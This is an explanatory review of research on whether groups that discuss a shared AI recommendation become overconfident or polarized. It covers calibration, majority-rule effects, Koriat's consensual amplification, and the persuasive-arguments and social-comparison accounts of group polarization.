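# Confidence Inflation and Polarization in Groups That Share AI Recommendations

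## What would it mean for a group to become overconfident or extreme about AI advice?

People who discuss a judgment with others often become more confident in it, and often move further in the direction they already leaned. Social psychologists have documented the second tendency since the early 1960s. Much of the research on AI advice has studied one person using one system, but juries, admissions committees and campaign teams decide together, and all their members may have read the same output. A shared AI recommendation is a piece of advice from an AI, seen by every member of a group, about a decision. It is an open question whether discussing such a recommendation leaves the group more confident in it, or committed to a more extreme version of it, than the evidence warrants.

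*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk in which groups of three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, all three members saw the same profile of eight facts, such as age, earlier crimes and the current charge. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. They discussed the case in a chatroom and could not move on until all of them had selected the same answer. Each member then separately rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. A correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents. COMPAS was right on 56.7 per cent of the profiles in the pool, so a group that always copied it would be wrong more than four times in ten.

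Suppose COMPAS predicts that the defendant will reoffend, the three group members chat for a few minutes, and all of them settle on "will reoffend" with a confidence of 4. We can't tell from this whether the discussion made them overconfident or extreme, because they may have been at 4 before it began, and their prediction may be right.

### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence is how likely a person thinks their answer is to be correct, and accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely the two match. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of those answers are correct. Overconfidence here means confidence that exceeds accuracy.

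*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identified three senses of "overconfidence" in the research literature: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly thinking oneself better than other people, and being too certain that a belief is accurate. For questions with two possible answers, the first and third are equivalent. Someone who is too sure of their answer when asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone also overestimates their chance of getting it right. A yes-or-no decision about AI advice also has two possible answers, so the gap between confidence and accuracy measures both of these senses, though not whether a group wrongly thinks itself better than other groups.

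Now suppose that people judge 100 cases alone, discuss them, and judge them again. Before the discussion, their average confidence is 70 per cent and their accuracy is 60 per cent. Afterwards, their confidence is 80 per cent and their accuracy is 62 per cent. The discussion made them slightly more accurate, but the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew from 10 points to 18. That 8-point increase is confidence inflation, a rise in confidence beyond any rise in accuracy.

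Inflation does not always end in overconfidence. If a group starts out 60 per cent confident and 70 per cent accurate, and discussion raises its confidence to 70 per cent without changing its accuracy, its confidence has inflated but it is better calibrated. This can plausibly happen, since people tend to underrate their performance on easy tasks and overrate it on hard ones, as Moore and Healy document. Comparing two groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy therefore requires giving both the same cases, or equally hard ones.

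Averages can also hide poor calibration. If someone gives half their answers with 50 per cent confidence and half with 90 per cent, and is right 70 per cent of the time in both halves, the average gap is zero although the stated numbers are uninformative. The gap can be calculated only if people state their confidence as a percentage, because a rating of 4 on a five-point scale can't be subtracted from an accuracy of 62 per cent. Chiang and colleagues instead looked at correct and incorrect decisions separately, reasoning that confidence should be high when a decision is right and low when it is wrong. That comparison can show whether people's confidence tracks their errors, but not whether it is too high overall.

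### Polarization inside one group

Group polarization is a shift after discussion to a more extreme position on the side that the members already favoured. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) calls the term "somewhat misleading", and it is easy to confuse with political polarization, which usually means that a population splits into opposing camps. In group polarization, the members of a single group converge on a position more extreme than their starting average.

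When several groups each become more extreme, they can form opposing camps. Two groups may start close together, one leaning slightly towards a proposal and the other slightly against it, and end up far apart if each talks only among its own members. The same could presumably happen when two committees receive the same AI recommendation, one inclined to trust it and the other to doubt it. Discussion within each committee might make the first trust the recommendation more and the second trust it less.

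"Extreme" here means far from the midpoint of the scale the researchers used, whether or not the position is correct. If the right answer lies near the end of the scale, a group can become more accurate by becoming more extreme.

A group's average position can become more extreme even as its members move closer, on average, to the midpoint of the scale. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the example of a group of four whose positions on a scale from −5 to +5 start at +5, +2, +1 and −2. After discussion, the dissenter moves from −2 to 0 and nobody else moves. The group average rises from +1.5 to +2, but the members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2. The two measures have also given different results on real data. Kogan and Wallach reported in 1966 that discussion did not make individual positions more extreme, but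 when Doise later reanalysed the same data using group averages, he found that groups had become more extreme.

The group's decision can also differ from what its members privately think. Sunstein uses "choice shift" for a change in the decision and "polarization" for a change in members' own judgments, and notes that either can happen without the other, though they usually occur together. For example, three officials might have to agree on how many months a court should supervise a defendant, and privately favour 14, 15 and 19. The third refuses to compromise, the others want to go home, and the group settles on 19. If all three would still give their original numbers in private, the group's choice has shifted without any member polarizing.

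### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose these officials can choose anything from 0 to 24 months, and an AI system has recommended more than the usual 12. A final decision above 12 counts as endorsing the recommendation, and endorsing it when it is wrong is over-reliance. Three quite different results could lead an observer to report that discussion "strengthened" the group's commitment to the AI.

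Groups might endorse the advice more often than individuals would. Suppose 60 per cent of officials would endorse it when deciding alone. If they are randomly assigned to groups of three that decide by majority, 64.8 per cent of the groups would endorse it (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). In groups of eleven, the figure is about 75 per cent. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, moving along the scale or becoming surer. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) shows more generally that, under majority rule, an answer most individuals prefer is even more popular among groups. It gives the example of the US presidential election in which a 6-point difference between Bush and Clinton among voters became a 37-point difference in the electoral college.

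The arithmetic is the same for good and bad advice. If 60 per cent of individuals would accept a wrong recommendation, majority voting raises over-reliance to 64.8 per cent; if only 40 per cent would, it lowers over-reliance to 35.2 per cent. If groups instead adopted the view of one member picked at random, they would endorse the advice exactly as often as individuals do.

Members might instead take a more extreme position. Three officials who favoured 14, 15 and 16 months after reading the advice might all favour 18 after discussing it. Their average distance from the midpoint would rise from 3 months to 6. All three would endorse the advice both before and after the discussion, so the number of endorsements would not change, and their confidence could easily stay at 70 per cent.

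The same officials might instead become more confident without changing their endorsement or position. They could stay at 14, 15 and 16 months while their confidence that supervision should exceed 12 months rises from 70 to 85 per cent. Whether this is confidence inflation depends on how often such judgments prove correct.

In practice the last two often occur together. Lamm and colleagues cite evidence that people with more extreme positions also hold them with more confidence. Measuring only one and inferring the other is still a mistake if the question is whether shared AI advice produces both.

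A yes-or-no decision, like the one about the defendant in the chatroom, cannot show extremity, because a member who has said "will reoffend" has no stronger position to move to. Averaging the answers can make it look as if positions became more extreme. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, a group that goes from two yeses and one no to a unanimous yes moves from an average of +0.33 to +1, even though only one person switched sides. Experiments with binary decisions can therefore measure endorsement, over-reliance and confidence, but a finding that groups endorse the AI more often does not show that individual positions polarized.

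Asking for a probability does not separate extremity from confidence. If a member raises their estimate of the chance that someone will reoffend from 65 to 80 per cent, they have moved further from the midpoint and become more confident in "yes", but these are the same change. To measure extremity and confidence separately, a study needs to ask for a quantity, such as months or money, and then ask how sure people are of their answer.

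The choice of task also affects what a study can measure. Many early polarization experiments asked about attitudes, such as what French students thought of de Gaulle or of Americans. These questions have no correct answer, so they can show polarization but not over-reliance or a gap between confidence and accuracy. Predictions about defendants can be checked against what happened, so they can show all three.

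### What a test has to compare

Suppose groups with AI advice are 80 per cent confident but only 62 per cent accurate. People who read the same advice alone might show the same gap. To control for this, Chiang and colleagues compared 92 groups with 93 individuals, all of whom had the advice. But if groups endorse the AI more often than individuals do, majority voting could still explain the difference. A stricter test would be to sort the individuals' private answers into simulated groups of three, apply majority rule, and check whether real groups endorse the AI more often than the simulated ones.

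Discussion alone might also make groups with AI advice look overconfident, if talking raises confidence about nearly everything. Ruling this out requires groups that discuss the same cases without the advice, and the 2023 experiment had none because both of its arms worked with COMPAS. A study of people working alone, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, shows why a no-AI baseline matters. Participants with AI advice were right 9 per cent of the time, which might suggest only that the questions were hard, but accuracy without AI was 27 per cent. Willingness to admit ignorance was 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it.

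Asking members for their private judgments before and after the group talks separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes a model for this, the experiment by James Stoner that started research on polarization. Graduate students of management answered twelve questions about risk on their own, reached a unanimous decision as a group, then answered alone again, knowing that they were free to differ from the group. In twelve of the thirteen groups, the decisions tended to be riskier than the members' earlier answers. When members answered alone again, 39 per cent of answers had moved towards risk, 16 per cent had moved towards caution, and 45 per cent had not moved.

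When a group shares an AI recommendation, members have to give their first private answer after reading the advice but before talking. Otherwise, the measured change combines the effects of the AI and the discussion. Natali et al. (2026) included a stage in which each member decides alone before the group deliberates. The later answer must also be private, because people may say things in a group that they don't believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people erred 36.8 per cent of the time when the rest of the group gave a plainly wrong answer. Sunstein notes that people make far fewer errors when experimenters ask for their answers in private.

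Asking twice could itself change the answers, since people may firm up a view merely by restating it. In the studies that Lamm and colleagues reviewed, people who answered twice without discussion did not become more extreme. Confidence is a different measure, though, and needs its own check. A full design therefore has some people take a second look alone while others talk, with and without AI. These invented figures give the growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

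| | Second look alone | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 2 | 6 |
| Same AI advice for everyone | 3 | 8 |

The 8 in the corner is the earlier example, where the gap grew from 10 to 18 points. Only 1 of those 8 points comes from combining discussion with shared AI advice, because a second look accounts for 3 and discussion without any AI adds 4. The 8 by itself is therefore not strong evidence that groups inflate AI advice.

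Finally, a test has to score cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong, because total accuracy can stay the same while reliance changes a great deal. Suppose the AI is right in 60 cases out of 100. Individuals endorse its advice in 45 of those 60 cases and in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong, so they are correct in 65 cases (45 good endorsements plus 20 rejected errors). Groups endorse it in 51 of the 60 and in 26 of the 40, so they are also correct in 65 cases (51 plus 14). Yet over-reliance, the share of wrong advice endorsed, is 65 per cent for groups and 50 per cent for individuals, while the share of right advice rejected is 15 per cent for groups and 25 per cent for individuals.

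Confidence needs the same split, but overconfidence can't be judged only from the cases where a group was wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated group that is 80 per cent sure will be wrong one time in five, and it will look overconfident each time. An experimenter who shows people only wrong advice can measure how often they accept it, but learns little about their calibration in ordinary use, which depends on how often the AI is right.

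## Does talking a judgment over raise confidence more than accuracy?

In most experiments on groups without AI, discussion makes people more confident but only sometimes more accurate. How much more confidence rises than accuracy depends mostly on the questions. Both can rise together on questions that most people get right at first, but when most start out wrong, discussion can leave them surer of a worse answer.

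### Why would talking make people surer?

The obvious explanation for higher confidence after a discussion is that people learn from each other. Someone who hears useful facts has good reason to be more confident, provided their answers improve too. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) tested this explanation in three studies. Participants talked with others but made their final decisions alone, so nobody had to compromise.

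Some of the decisions were sports predictions. Talking made people more confident in these predictions but didn't improve their accuracy, calibration or resolution (how much more confident people are in their correct predictions than in their wrong ones). If people had gathered useful information by talking, more of their predictions should have come true, or they might at least have learned which ones to trust, which would have improved their calibration or resolution.

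Heath and Gonzalez also applied a simpler test, which they call responsiveness. People who hear evidence against their choice should change it, or at least become less sure of it. They tested this with the kind of risk dilemmas used in early polarization experiments and found little responsiveness. Even people whose partners all disagreed with them often failed to respond.

Heath and Gonzalez attribute the rise in confidence to "rationale construction". They argue that explaining a choice to other people requires assembling reasons for it, which makes you surer. In their third study, people who built a case for their position alone also became more confident. Heath and Gonzalez call this test preliminary, and it doesn't show how much of the rise in an ordinary discussion comes from justifying oneself. But it suggests that a silent second look is too weak a control for discussion, and that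 having people write down their reasons alone might be a better one.

Groups can be more confident than individuals without being more overconfident. Sniezek and Henry (1989) asked people, working alone and in groups of three, to estimate how often each of 15 causes of death occurs in the United States. For each cause, they had to give a range that they were 99 per cent sure contained the true figure. The groups gave narrower ranges, indicating greater confidence, but their estimates were also more accurate. According to Collins's *Group deliberation*, groups and individuals were about equally overprecise, meaning too sure that their ranges contained the true figure. However, 98 per cent of participants believed that their group's judgments were in the more accurate half of all groups' judgments.

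### What happens when outside advice arrives

A group's extra confidence can also affect how it treats new information. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller compared people who made estimates alone with people who worked in pairs. The 252 participants estimated nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce, then saw estimates by other individuals and pairs and could revise their own. Each of the two rounds carried a $30 bonus, minus a dollar for every percentage point of error.

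Pairs were more confident than individuals and gave less weight to other people's estimates. In their analysis, Minson and Mueller attributed the lower weight to the higher confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, pairs were marginally more accurate than individuals at first, but this advantage disappeared after both revised their estimates. Pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had moved further towards other people's estimates.

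Critics objected that pairs are right to give advice less weight than individuals do. A pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so one adviser's estimate is one opinion out of three and deserves a third of the weight. For someone working alone, it is one opinion out of two and deserves half. Pairs should therefore give advice about two thirds as much weight as individuals do, and the critics found roughly that ratio when they reanalysed the original data. On this reading, pairs are about as stubborn as individuals. Both gave advice too little weight by the critics' standard, with pairs giving a single adviser 19 per cent instead of 33, and individuals giving an advising pair 33 per cent instead of 67.

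Minson and Mueller replied that this arithmetic works only if the pair's two opinions are independent. Their pairs had talked without first committing to separate estimates, as people often do at work, so each member's view had influenced the other's. If a joint estimate contains less information than two independent opinions, outside advice deserves more than a third of the weight, and the pairs again look more stubborn. This can't be settled from the original data, because nobody recorded each member's own estimate before the pair talked.

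The pairs in this experiment received the advice after they had made up their minds, whereas the groups of three that Chiang and colleagues studied saw the COMPAS prediction before they started talking. We therefore can't infer that such groups would discount AI advice in the same way.

### When agreement is good evidence

People can learn from a discussion even if nobody mentions a new fact, because finding out that someone else reached the same answer is evidence. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) measured how people respond to this evidence in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*. Sixteen pairs of men watched two brief displays of striped patches and said which one contained a patch with higher contrast. The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that each man would be right about 70 per cent of the time.

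If two people independently answer questions with two options, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, both will be right in 49 per cent of cases and both wrong in 9 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84 per cent. Someone whose confidence rises from 70 to 84 per cent on hearing that their partner agrees is well calibrated, even if the two discuss nothing further.

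Each man first bet up to £1 on his own answer, then settled on a joint answer and a joint bet with his partner. Joint bets were larger than individual bets when the two had initially agreed and somewhat smaller when they had disagreed, and agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them. Accuracy followed the same pattern, so the pairs' confidence generally rose when it should have. The pattern held partly because pairs resolved their disagreements correctly much more often than chance.

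These pairs had two advantages. Each man had looked at the display for himself, so their errors were largely independent, and on most trials they found out afterwards whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable their agreement was. Members of a group who have all read the same advice lack at least some of that independence.

### When most people make the same mistake

Agreement can mislead when most people are likely to make the same error on a question. The psychologist Asher Koriat gives the example of two people who disagree about a capital city. The more confident person is more likely to be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

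*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) explains this with a model of where confidence comes from. People choosing between two answers recall a small sample of clues, pick the answer most of the clues support, and feel more confident the more consistently the clues support it. People with similar experience draw their clues from the same pool. People can't check their clues against the truth, so consistent clues make them confident whether or not the answer is right.

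Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of the clues in the pool favour Sydney and that each person recalls five of them at random. About 84 per cent of people will recall at least three clues for Sydney and choose it, with an average of 3.8 clues supporting their answer. The 16 per cent who correctly choose Canberra will have only 3.2 supporting clues on average, so they will be less confident. If two people pool their clues and recall ten different ones between them, they will choose Sydney about 90 per cent of the time, assuming ties are split evenly. Pooling therefore cuts accuracy from 16 to 10 per cent. If the popular answer had been correct, pooling would have raised accuracy from 84 to 90 per cent.

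In consensual amplification, discussion strengthens whichever answer most individuals already give, right or wrong. In 2012, Koriat tested part of this idea without discussion. People judged alone which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat then matched them into imaginary pairs and used the more confident member's answer as the pair's answer. On items that most people got right, the pairs answered 86 per cent correctly, compared with 82 per cent for their better members. On items that most people got wrong, the pairs answered 20 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent for their worse members.

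Real pairs might do better, since people who talk can raise doubts and spot each other's errors. Koriat tested this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (2015) with two experiments, each with 40 pairs of students at the University of Haifa.

In the first experiment, the students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, across 16 items. Koriat chose half of the items because most people had got them wrong in an earlier study. Each student first answered alone and rated the chance of being right from 50 to 100 per cent. The pair then talked for as long as they liked and agreed on an answer, and each student separately rated their confidence in it.

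After discussion, accuracy rose from 82 to about 86 per cent on the items that most people got right, and fell from 33 to about 28 per cent on the misleading ones. These changes largely offset each other, so overall accuracy was 57.7 per cent alone and 57.2 per cent together. Confidence rose by about 7 points on both kinds of item. When pairs gave a wrong joint answer to a misleading item, their confidence had risen from 72 to 80 per cent.

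On the items that most people got right, the students had been underconfident when they answered alone, so the extra confidence brought them closer to their accuracy. Across all 16 items, though, almost none of the rise in confidence was matched by a rise in accuracy.

Some of the extra confidence seems to have come from agreement. In two thirds of the trials, partners had given the same answer before talking. They always kept that answer, after talking for less than six seconds on average, and their confidence rose from 75 to 83 per cent. Agreement was some evidence that an answer was right, since about 62 per cent of these answers were correct, compared with 58 per cent of individual answers overall. But the rise in confidence was about twice as large as this 4-point difference in accuracy.

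When partners disagreed, one of them had to be wrong, so choosing at random would have produced a correct answer half the time. The pairs talked for 73 seconds on average, and Koriat's figures imply that they were then right in about 49 per cent of these trials. Their confidence still rose, from 72 to 76 per cent. Students who had given up their own answer were 72 per cent confident in their partner's, about as confident as students had been in their own answers before the discussion. Agreement can't explain the rise, because the partners began by disagreeing. Rationale construction might, since the pairs had spent more than a minute producing reasons. The men in the contrast experiment, who had regular feedback, bet less after disagreeing.

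The second experiment used true-or-false geography questions. One misleading item was "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false, though many people picture South America directly below North America. Students answered every question alone, then in pairs, then alone again. Joint answers were more accurate than individual ones on ordinary questions (89 per cent against 79) but less accurate on misleading ones (21 per cent against 34).

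The last round is especially useful because the students no longer had to agree with anyone. On the ordinary questions, their accuracy was 3.6 points higher than in the first round and their confidence 3.3 points higher, so discussion had not raised confidence more than accuracy. On the misleading questions, accuracy was 8.4 points lower and confidence 4.8 points higher, which widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 points.

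Neither experiment had students answer again without discussion, so some of the rise in confidence may come from answering twice. Repetition is less likely to explain the changes in accuracy, because Koriat's earlier work found little systematic change when people answered the same questions again.

Following the more confident partner explains only part of the amplification. When partners disagreed, the joint answer matched the more confident partner's in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second. Across both experiments, pairs were right on about 25 per cent of the misleading items, compared with the 31 per cent they would have got right by always following the more confident member. On the ordinary items, they did about 4 points better than this rule would have. This pattern would be expected if partners contribute different clues and most of the available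 clues favour the same answer.

How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on how common misleading questions are. Koriat selected them on purpose and describes them as relatively rare, so a group working through a typical set of questions should show much less confidence inflation. But the group probably won't recognize the misleading questions it does get, because Koriat reports that people fail to pick them out even after being warned that the set contains some.

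### When discussion improves the answer

Some questions have an answer that a person can prove to others. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first say that the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who sees that it costs 5 cents can prove it in one line of arithmetic. In 2014, Trouche, Sander and Mercier studied problems of this kind. As Koriat describes their results, many people who heard an argument against their wrong answer switched to the right one, however confident they had been. Groups also tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than those who were wrong.

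A member with the right answer can prove it to the group only if that member understands it and is willing to explain it, and the others know enough to follow. Other researchers have found that confident members have extra influence even on problems whose answers can be proved. Still, consensual amplification clearly has limits, since a correct minority can win if it can show its work. Members can't easily prove the length of a crooked line or the longitude of Lima in conversation, though, without a ruler or a map.

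Estimates of quantities fall in between. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) reports that estimates made with discussion were more accurate than independent ones. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment with a live audience in which 280 groups of five discussed their estimates. The average of four groups' answers was closer to the truth than the average of all 1,400 individual answers.

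Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) found more mixed results. They observed 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams, who estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Each person gave an estimate and a confidence rating, talked with the others for two or three minutes, and then gave a new estimate without having to reach a consensus. The researchers compared the average estimate before and after discussion. The initial average is hard to improve on because individual errors partly cancel out in it.

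In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, Silver said that groups became more confident about 90 per cent of the time but more accurate only about 55 or 60 per cent of the time. So at least 30 per cent of the discussions must have raised confidence without improving accuracy. Silver and Mellers call this "the illusion of effective discussion", a name they describe as tentative. These figures don't show how much confidence rose. Silver also said it was still unclear whether seeing other people's answers is enough to raise confidence or whether people have to interact.

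The best predictor of whether a discussion would help was whether the members who knew more were also more confident. Suppose four people estimate the population of a country with 30 million inhabitants, guessing 28, 20, 10 and 5 million. The others will probably move towards a good answer if the person who said 28 million is the most confident, and towards a bad one if the most confident is the person who said 5 million. Silver and colleagues call the first kind of group "collectively calibrated". The term refers only to how confident members are relative to each other, so the group could benefit from talking even if all four were badly overconfident.

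The clearest cases of discussion that doesn't inflate confidence come from forecasting tournaments, where people estimate the probability of geopolitical events and later find out what happened. Mellers et al. (2014) found that working in teams improved both the calibration and the resolution of forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that teamwork combined with training cut forecasters' overconfidence to 1 per cent. These forecasters had far more opportunity to learn from their mistakes than students who answer 16 questions about lines and never see the results.

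### A result that seems to contradict consensual amplification

A recent experiment on political facts found nearly the opposite of what Koriat found. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 University of Pittsburgh students judge whether statements were true or false. Some statements were about facts such as unemployment or the national debt, and others were claims by politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Students first gave the probability that each statement was true. They then voted in groups of five, with the majority deciding, and each member earned a dollar if the group's decision was right. Some groups could exchange typed messages for up to three minutes before each vote, while others voted without communicating.

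Groups that chatted made the right decision 60 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for silent groups. Burdea and Woon then divided the statements by how many students had leaned the right way at the start. Chatting doubled the groups' accuracy from 22 to 44 per cent on the hard statements, where fewer than 40 per cent of students had leaned the right way. It lowered accuracy from 92 to 83 per cent on the easy ones, where more than 60 per cent had.

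Much of the conflict with Koriat arises because the studies compared discussion with different baselines. Koriat compared joint answers with the same people's individual answers, whereas Burdea and Woon compared groups that chatted with groups that voted in silence. Majority rule mathematically amplifies the popular answer, even without discussion. The table shows individual accuracy alongside both sets of group results. For the political statements, the individual column shows the votes of students who did not chat.

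| Percentage correct | Individuals | Silent majority vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat, lines, most people right | 82 | – | 86 |
| Koriat, lines, most people wrong | 33 | – | 28 |
| Koriat, geography, most people right | 79 | – | 89 |
| Koriat, geography, most people wrong | 34 | – | 21 |
| Burdea and Woon, easy statements | 77 | 92 | 83 |
| Burdea and Woon, hard statements | 33 | 22 | 44 |

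In all the experiments, groups that talked did better than individuals alone on questions that most people get right. Chatting looks harmful on the easy statements only because silent voting does even better. If five people vote independently and each has a 77 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time, and the silent groups matched that figure. Students who chatted voted correctly slightly more often (81 per cent), but they tended to vote the same way, which leaves a group hardly more accurate than one of its members. Between 65 and 70 per cent of their votes were unanimous, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in silent groups.

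Burdea and Woon suggest another reason: students confused each other about things they already knew. On easy statements, groups did tend to be less accurate when more of their messages were replies to earlier ones. Confusion may have affected some groups, but it doesn't fit well with the rise in individual accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent.

The results conflict mainly on questions that most people get wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 33 to 44 per cent in Pittsburgh and lowered it in both Haifa experiments. The Pittsburgh students don't seem to have been less confident in their mistaken views than Koriat's students in Haifa. Before discussion, the Pittsburgh students gave the correct answer an average probability of 39 per cent on the hard statements. Koriat's students were right on 34 per cent of the misleading geography questions and about 80 per cent confident in their answers, so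 they gave the correct answer an average probability of about 40 per cent.

A more plausible explanation is that different students know different facts relevant to a political question. One may remember an unemployment figure and another when a recession began, and either can change the others' minds by mentioning it. By contrast, students comparing two lines are looking at the same thing, and students who misplace Lima probably share the same distorted mental map. Group size may matter as well. If a third of people have the right answer, the chance that at least one member has it is about 87 per cent in a group of five but only about 56 per cent in a pair. Koriat expected stronger social pressure to make larger groups amplify errors more, and that may still be true when nobody can prove the answer.

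The chat records only partly support this explanation. Students exchanged more messages, and more facts and arguments, about statements that weren't easy. But groups with a higher share of facts and arguments were no more likely to be right. Groups did better when their most talkative and most confident members were right at the start, much as in the estimation study by Silver and colleagues. The analysis by difficulty was exploratory, and the benefit on hard statements was statistically clear only for politicians' claims.

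Exchanging reasons may also matter more than learning others' answers. Burdea and Woon cite an earlier experiment by Morton, Piovesan and Tyran in which people saw how members of similar groups had answered but could not talk to them. Seeing those answers made majority votes worse on questions that most people got wrong.

Two of the Pittsburgh statements show how much a group's accuracy depends on whether anyone can back up the right answer. One was that the first Summer Olympics, in 1896, took place in Rome. Every group that chatted correctly rejected it, presumably because it took only one person who remembered Athens to correct the others. The other was a senator's claim that 90 per cent of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales. PolitiFact rated it true, but a student who believed it would have had trouble proving a poll result from memory, and every group that discussed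 it got it wrong.

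## Why does discussion push groups toward extremes?

When groups discuss questions with no provable answer, such as how much risk an engineer should take to get a better job, they tend to move further in the direction their members already leaned. Psychologists have argued about the reason since the 1960s. The two explanations with the most support are that members hear new arguments for the side they favour and that they adjust their views once they learn where the others stand. Some of the shift may also come from how groups turn opinions into decisions or how researchers measure opinions.

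### From the risky shift to group polarization

For his 1961 master's thesis at MIT, James Stoner used a questionnaire that included the case of Mr A, an engineer with a job for life on a modest salary. A new company with an uncertain future offers Mr A higher pay and perhaps a share in the business. Participants choose the lowest chance of the company succeeding, from 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, at which they would advise him to move, or they can answer "never". A lower number means accepting more risk. Earlier research had led psychologists to expect groups to settle near the average of their members' views. Stoner's groups mostly gave riskier advice than that, so researchers called the effect the "risky shift" and looked for its causes in how people think about risk.

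In 1968 Stoner found that the direction in which discussion moved a group depended on widely held values. Groups became riskier on dilemmas where people normally favour the risky option, and more cautious where people normally favour the safe one. A popular explanation had been that groups dilute responsibility. Someone who gives bad advice alone takes all the blame, while five people who give it together can each feel less accountable and so be bolder. This doesn't explain why some dilemmas made groups more cautious.

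In 1969, Moscovici and Zavalloni ran a version of the experiment that involved no risk. They asked Parisian secondary school students how far they agreed with political statements, for example that President de Gaulle was too old for his job, or that the United States always used economic aid to apply political pressure. The students answered on a scale from −3 (total disagreement) to +3 (total agreement), discussed the statements in groups of four, and then answered again. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* (Turner and Smaldino, 2020) reports that the average rose from 1.36 to 1.82 in the ten groups that discussed de Gaulle, and from 0.88 to 1.69 in the five that discussed the Americans. Because the effect appeared without risk, Moscovici and Zavalloni gave it a more general name, group polarization.

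A year later, Myers and Bishop showed that discussion can move groups' attitudes further apart. They sorted students by racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues in groups of four to seven. On a scale from −9 (most prejudiced) to +9 (least prejudiced), the low-prejudice groups moved 0.47 points towards tolerance and the high-prejudice groups moved 1.30 points towards prejudice. Groups in the middle moved 0.64 points towards prejudice.

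Myers and Lamm reviewed the field in 1976 and described group polarization as a general pattern. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *On a danger of deliberative democracy* gives examples from research in over a dozen countries. The effect is usually modest, though. The psychologist Roger Brown ran a group polarization experiment as a classroom exercise for many years. Turner (2021) recounts in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization* that Brown warned students beforehand that the effect is not large and doesn't appear in every group.

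### New arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the persuasive-arguments account in the 1970s. They held that people come to a discussion knowing some of the arguments for and against a choice, and lean whichever way those arguments point. If most members lean the same way, most of the arguments they can offer favour that side. Members therefore hear mainly new reasons for what they already believed. How much an argument moves the group depends on which side it supports, how persuasive it is, and how many members had not already thought of it.

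Suppose three people are considering a proposal. Each knows two arguments for it that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against it. If every argument is equally strong, each person starts at +1, with two arguments for and one against. Once they have shared everything, each knows six arguments for and one against and moves to +5, even though nobody has reasoned badly or given in to pressure.

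Counting how many people each argument is new to gives the same result. Each of the six favourable arguments is new to two of the three members, so it adds two thirds of a point to the group's average, and together they add 4 points. The counter-argument is new to nobody, so mentioning it does not change the average.

The outcome depends on which arguments the members have in common. In all three cases below, the members start at +1:

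| What each of the three members knows | After sharing everything |
|---|---|
| Two different arguments for, the same one against | +5 |
| The same two arguments for, the same one against | +1 |
| The same two arguments for, a different one against | −1 |

In the last case, three people who all favour the proposal talk themselves out of it because each had a different doubt. Predicting a shift therefore requires knowing both whether members agree and whether they agree for the same reasons. The second matters a great deal when everyone has read the same AI advice.

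Ebbesen and Bowers tested part of this account in 1974 by varying the proportion of risky and cautious arguments that people heard. People shifted towards the side with more arguments. But an argument's influence may depend on more than its content. In 1973, Burnstein and Vinokur had some participants argue for choices they had not made, and these insincere arguments had little influence. Burnstein and Vinokur could reply that people argue less well for something they don't believe. Turner suggests that people with more extreme views are more persuasive because they are more confident. In that case, an argument's effect would depend partly on who makes it.

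### Learning where others stand

According to the social-comparison account, people want to see themselves, and have others see them, as above average in whatever the group values. Suppose four friends all admire boldness and like to think of themselves as a little bolder than average. Each would advise Mr A to move if the company had a 5 in 10 chance, and guesses that the others would want 7 in 10. When they compare answers, they find that all four said 5, so none of them is bolder than average, and anyone who still wants to be has to accept lower odds, such as 3 in 10.

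In another version, people privately favour a strong position but at first give a milder answer because they assume that others would disapprove. Once they hear that others agree, they feel safe saying what they think. This version suggests that discussion mostly changes what people are willing to say, whereas the competition among the four friends might change what they believe.

If comparison is enough to cause polarization, people should shift after merely seeing each other's positions. Turner lists several experiments in which they did, starting with one by Teger and Pruitt in 1967. In a series of blackjack studies in the 1970s, Blascovich and colleagues found that players took more risk after only seeing what other members of their group had bet.

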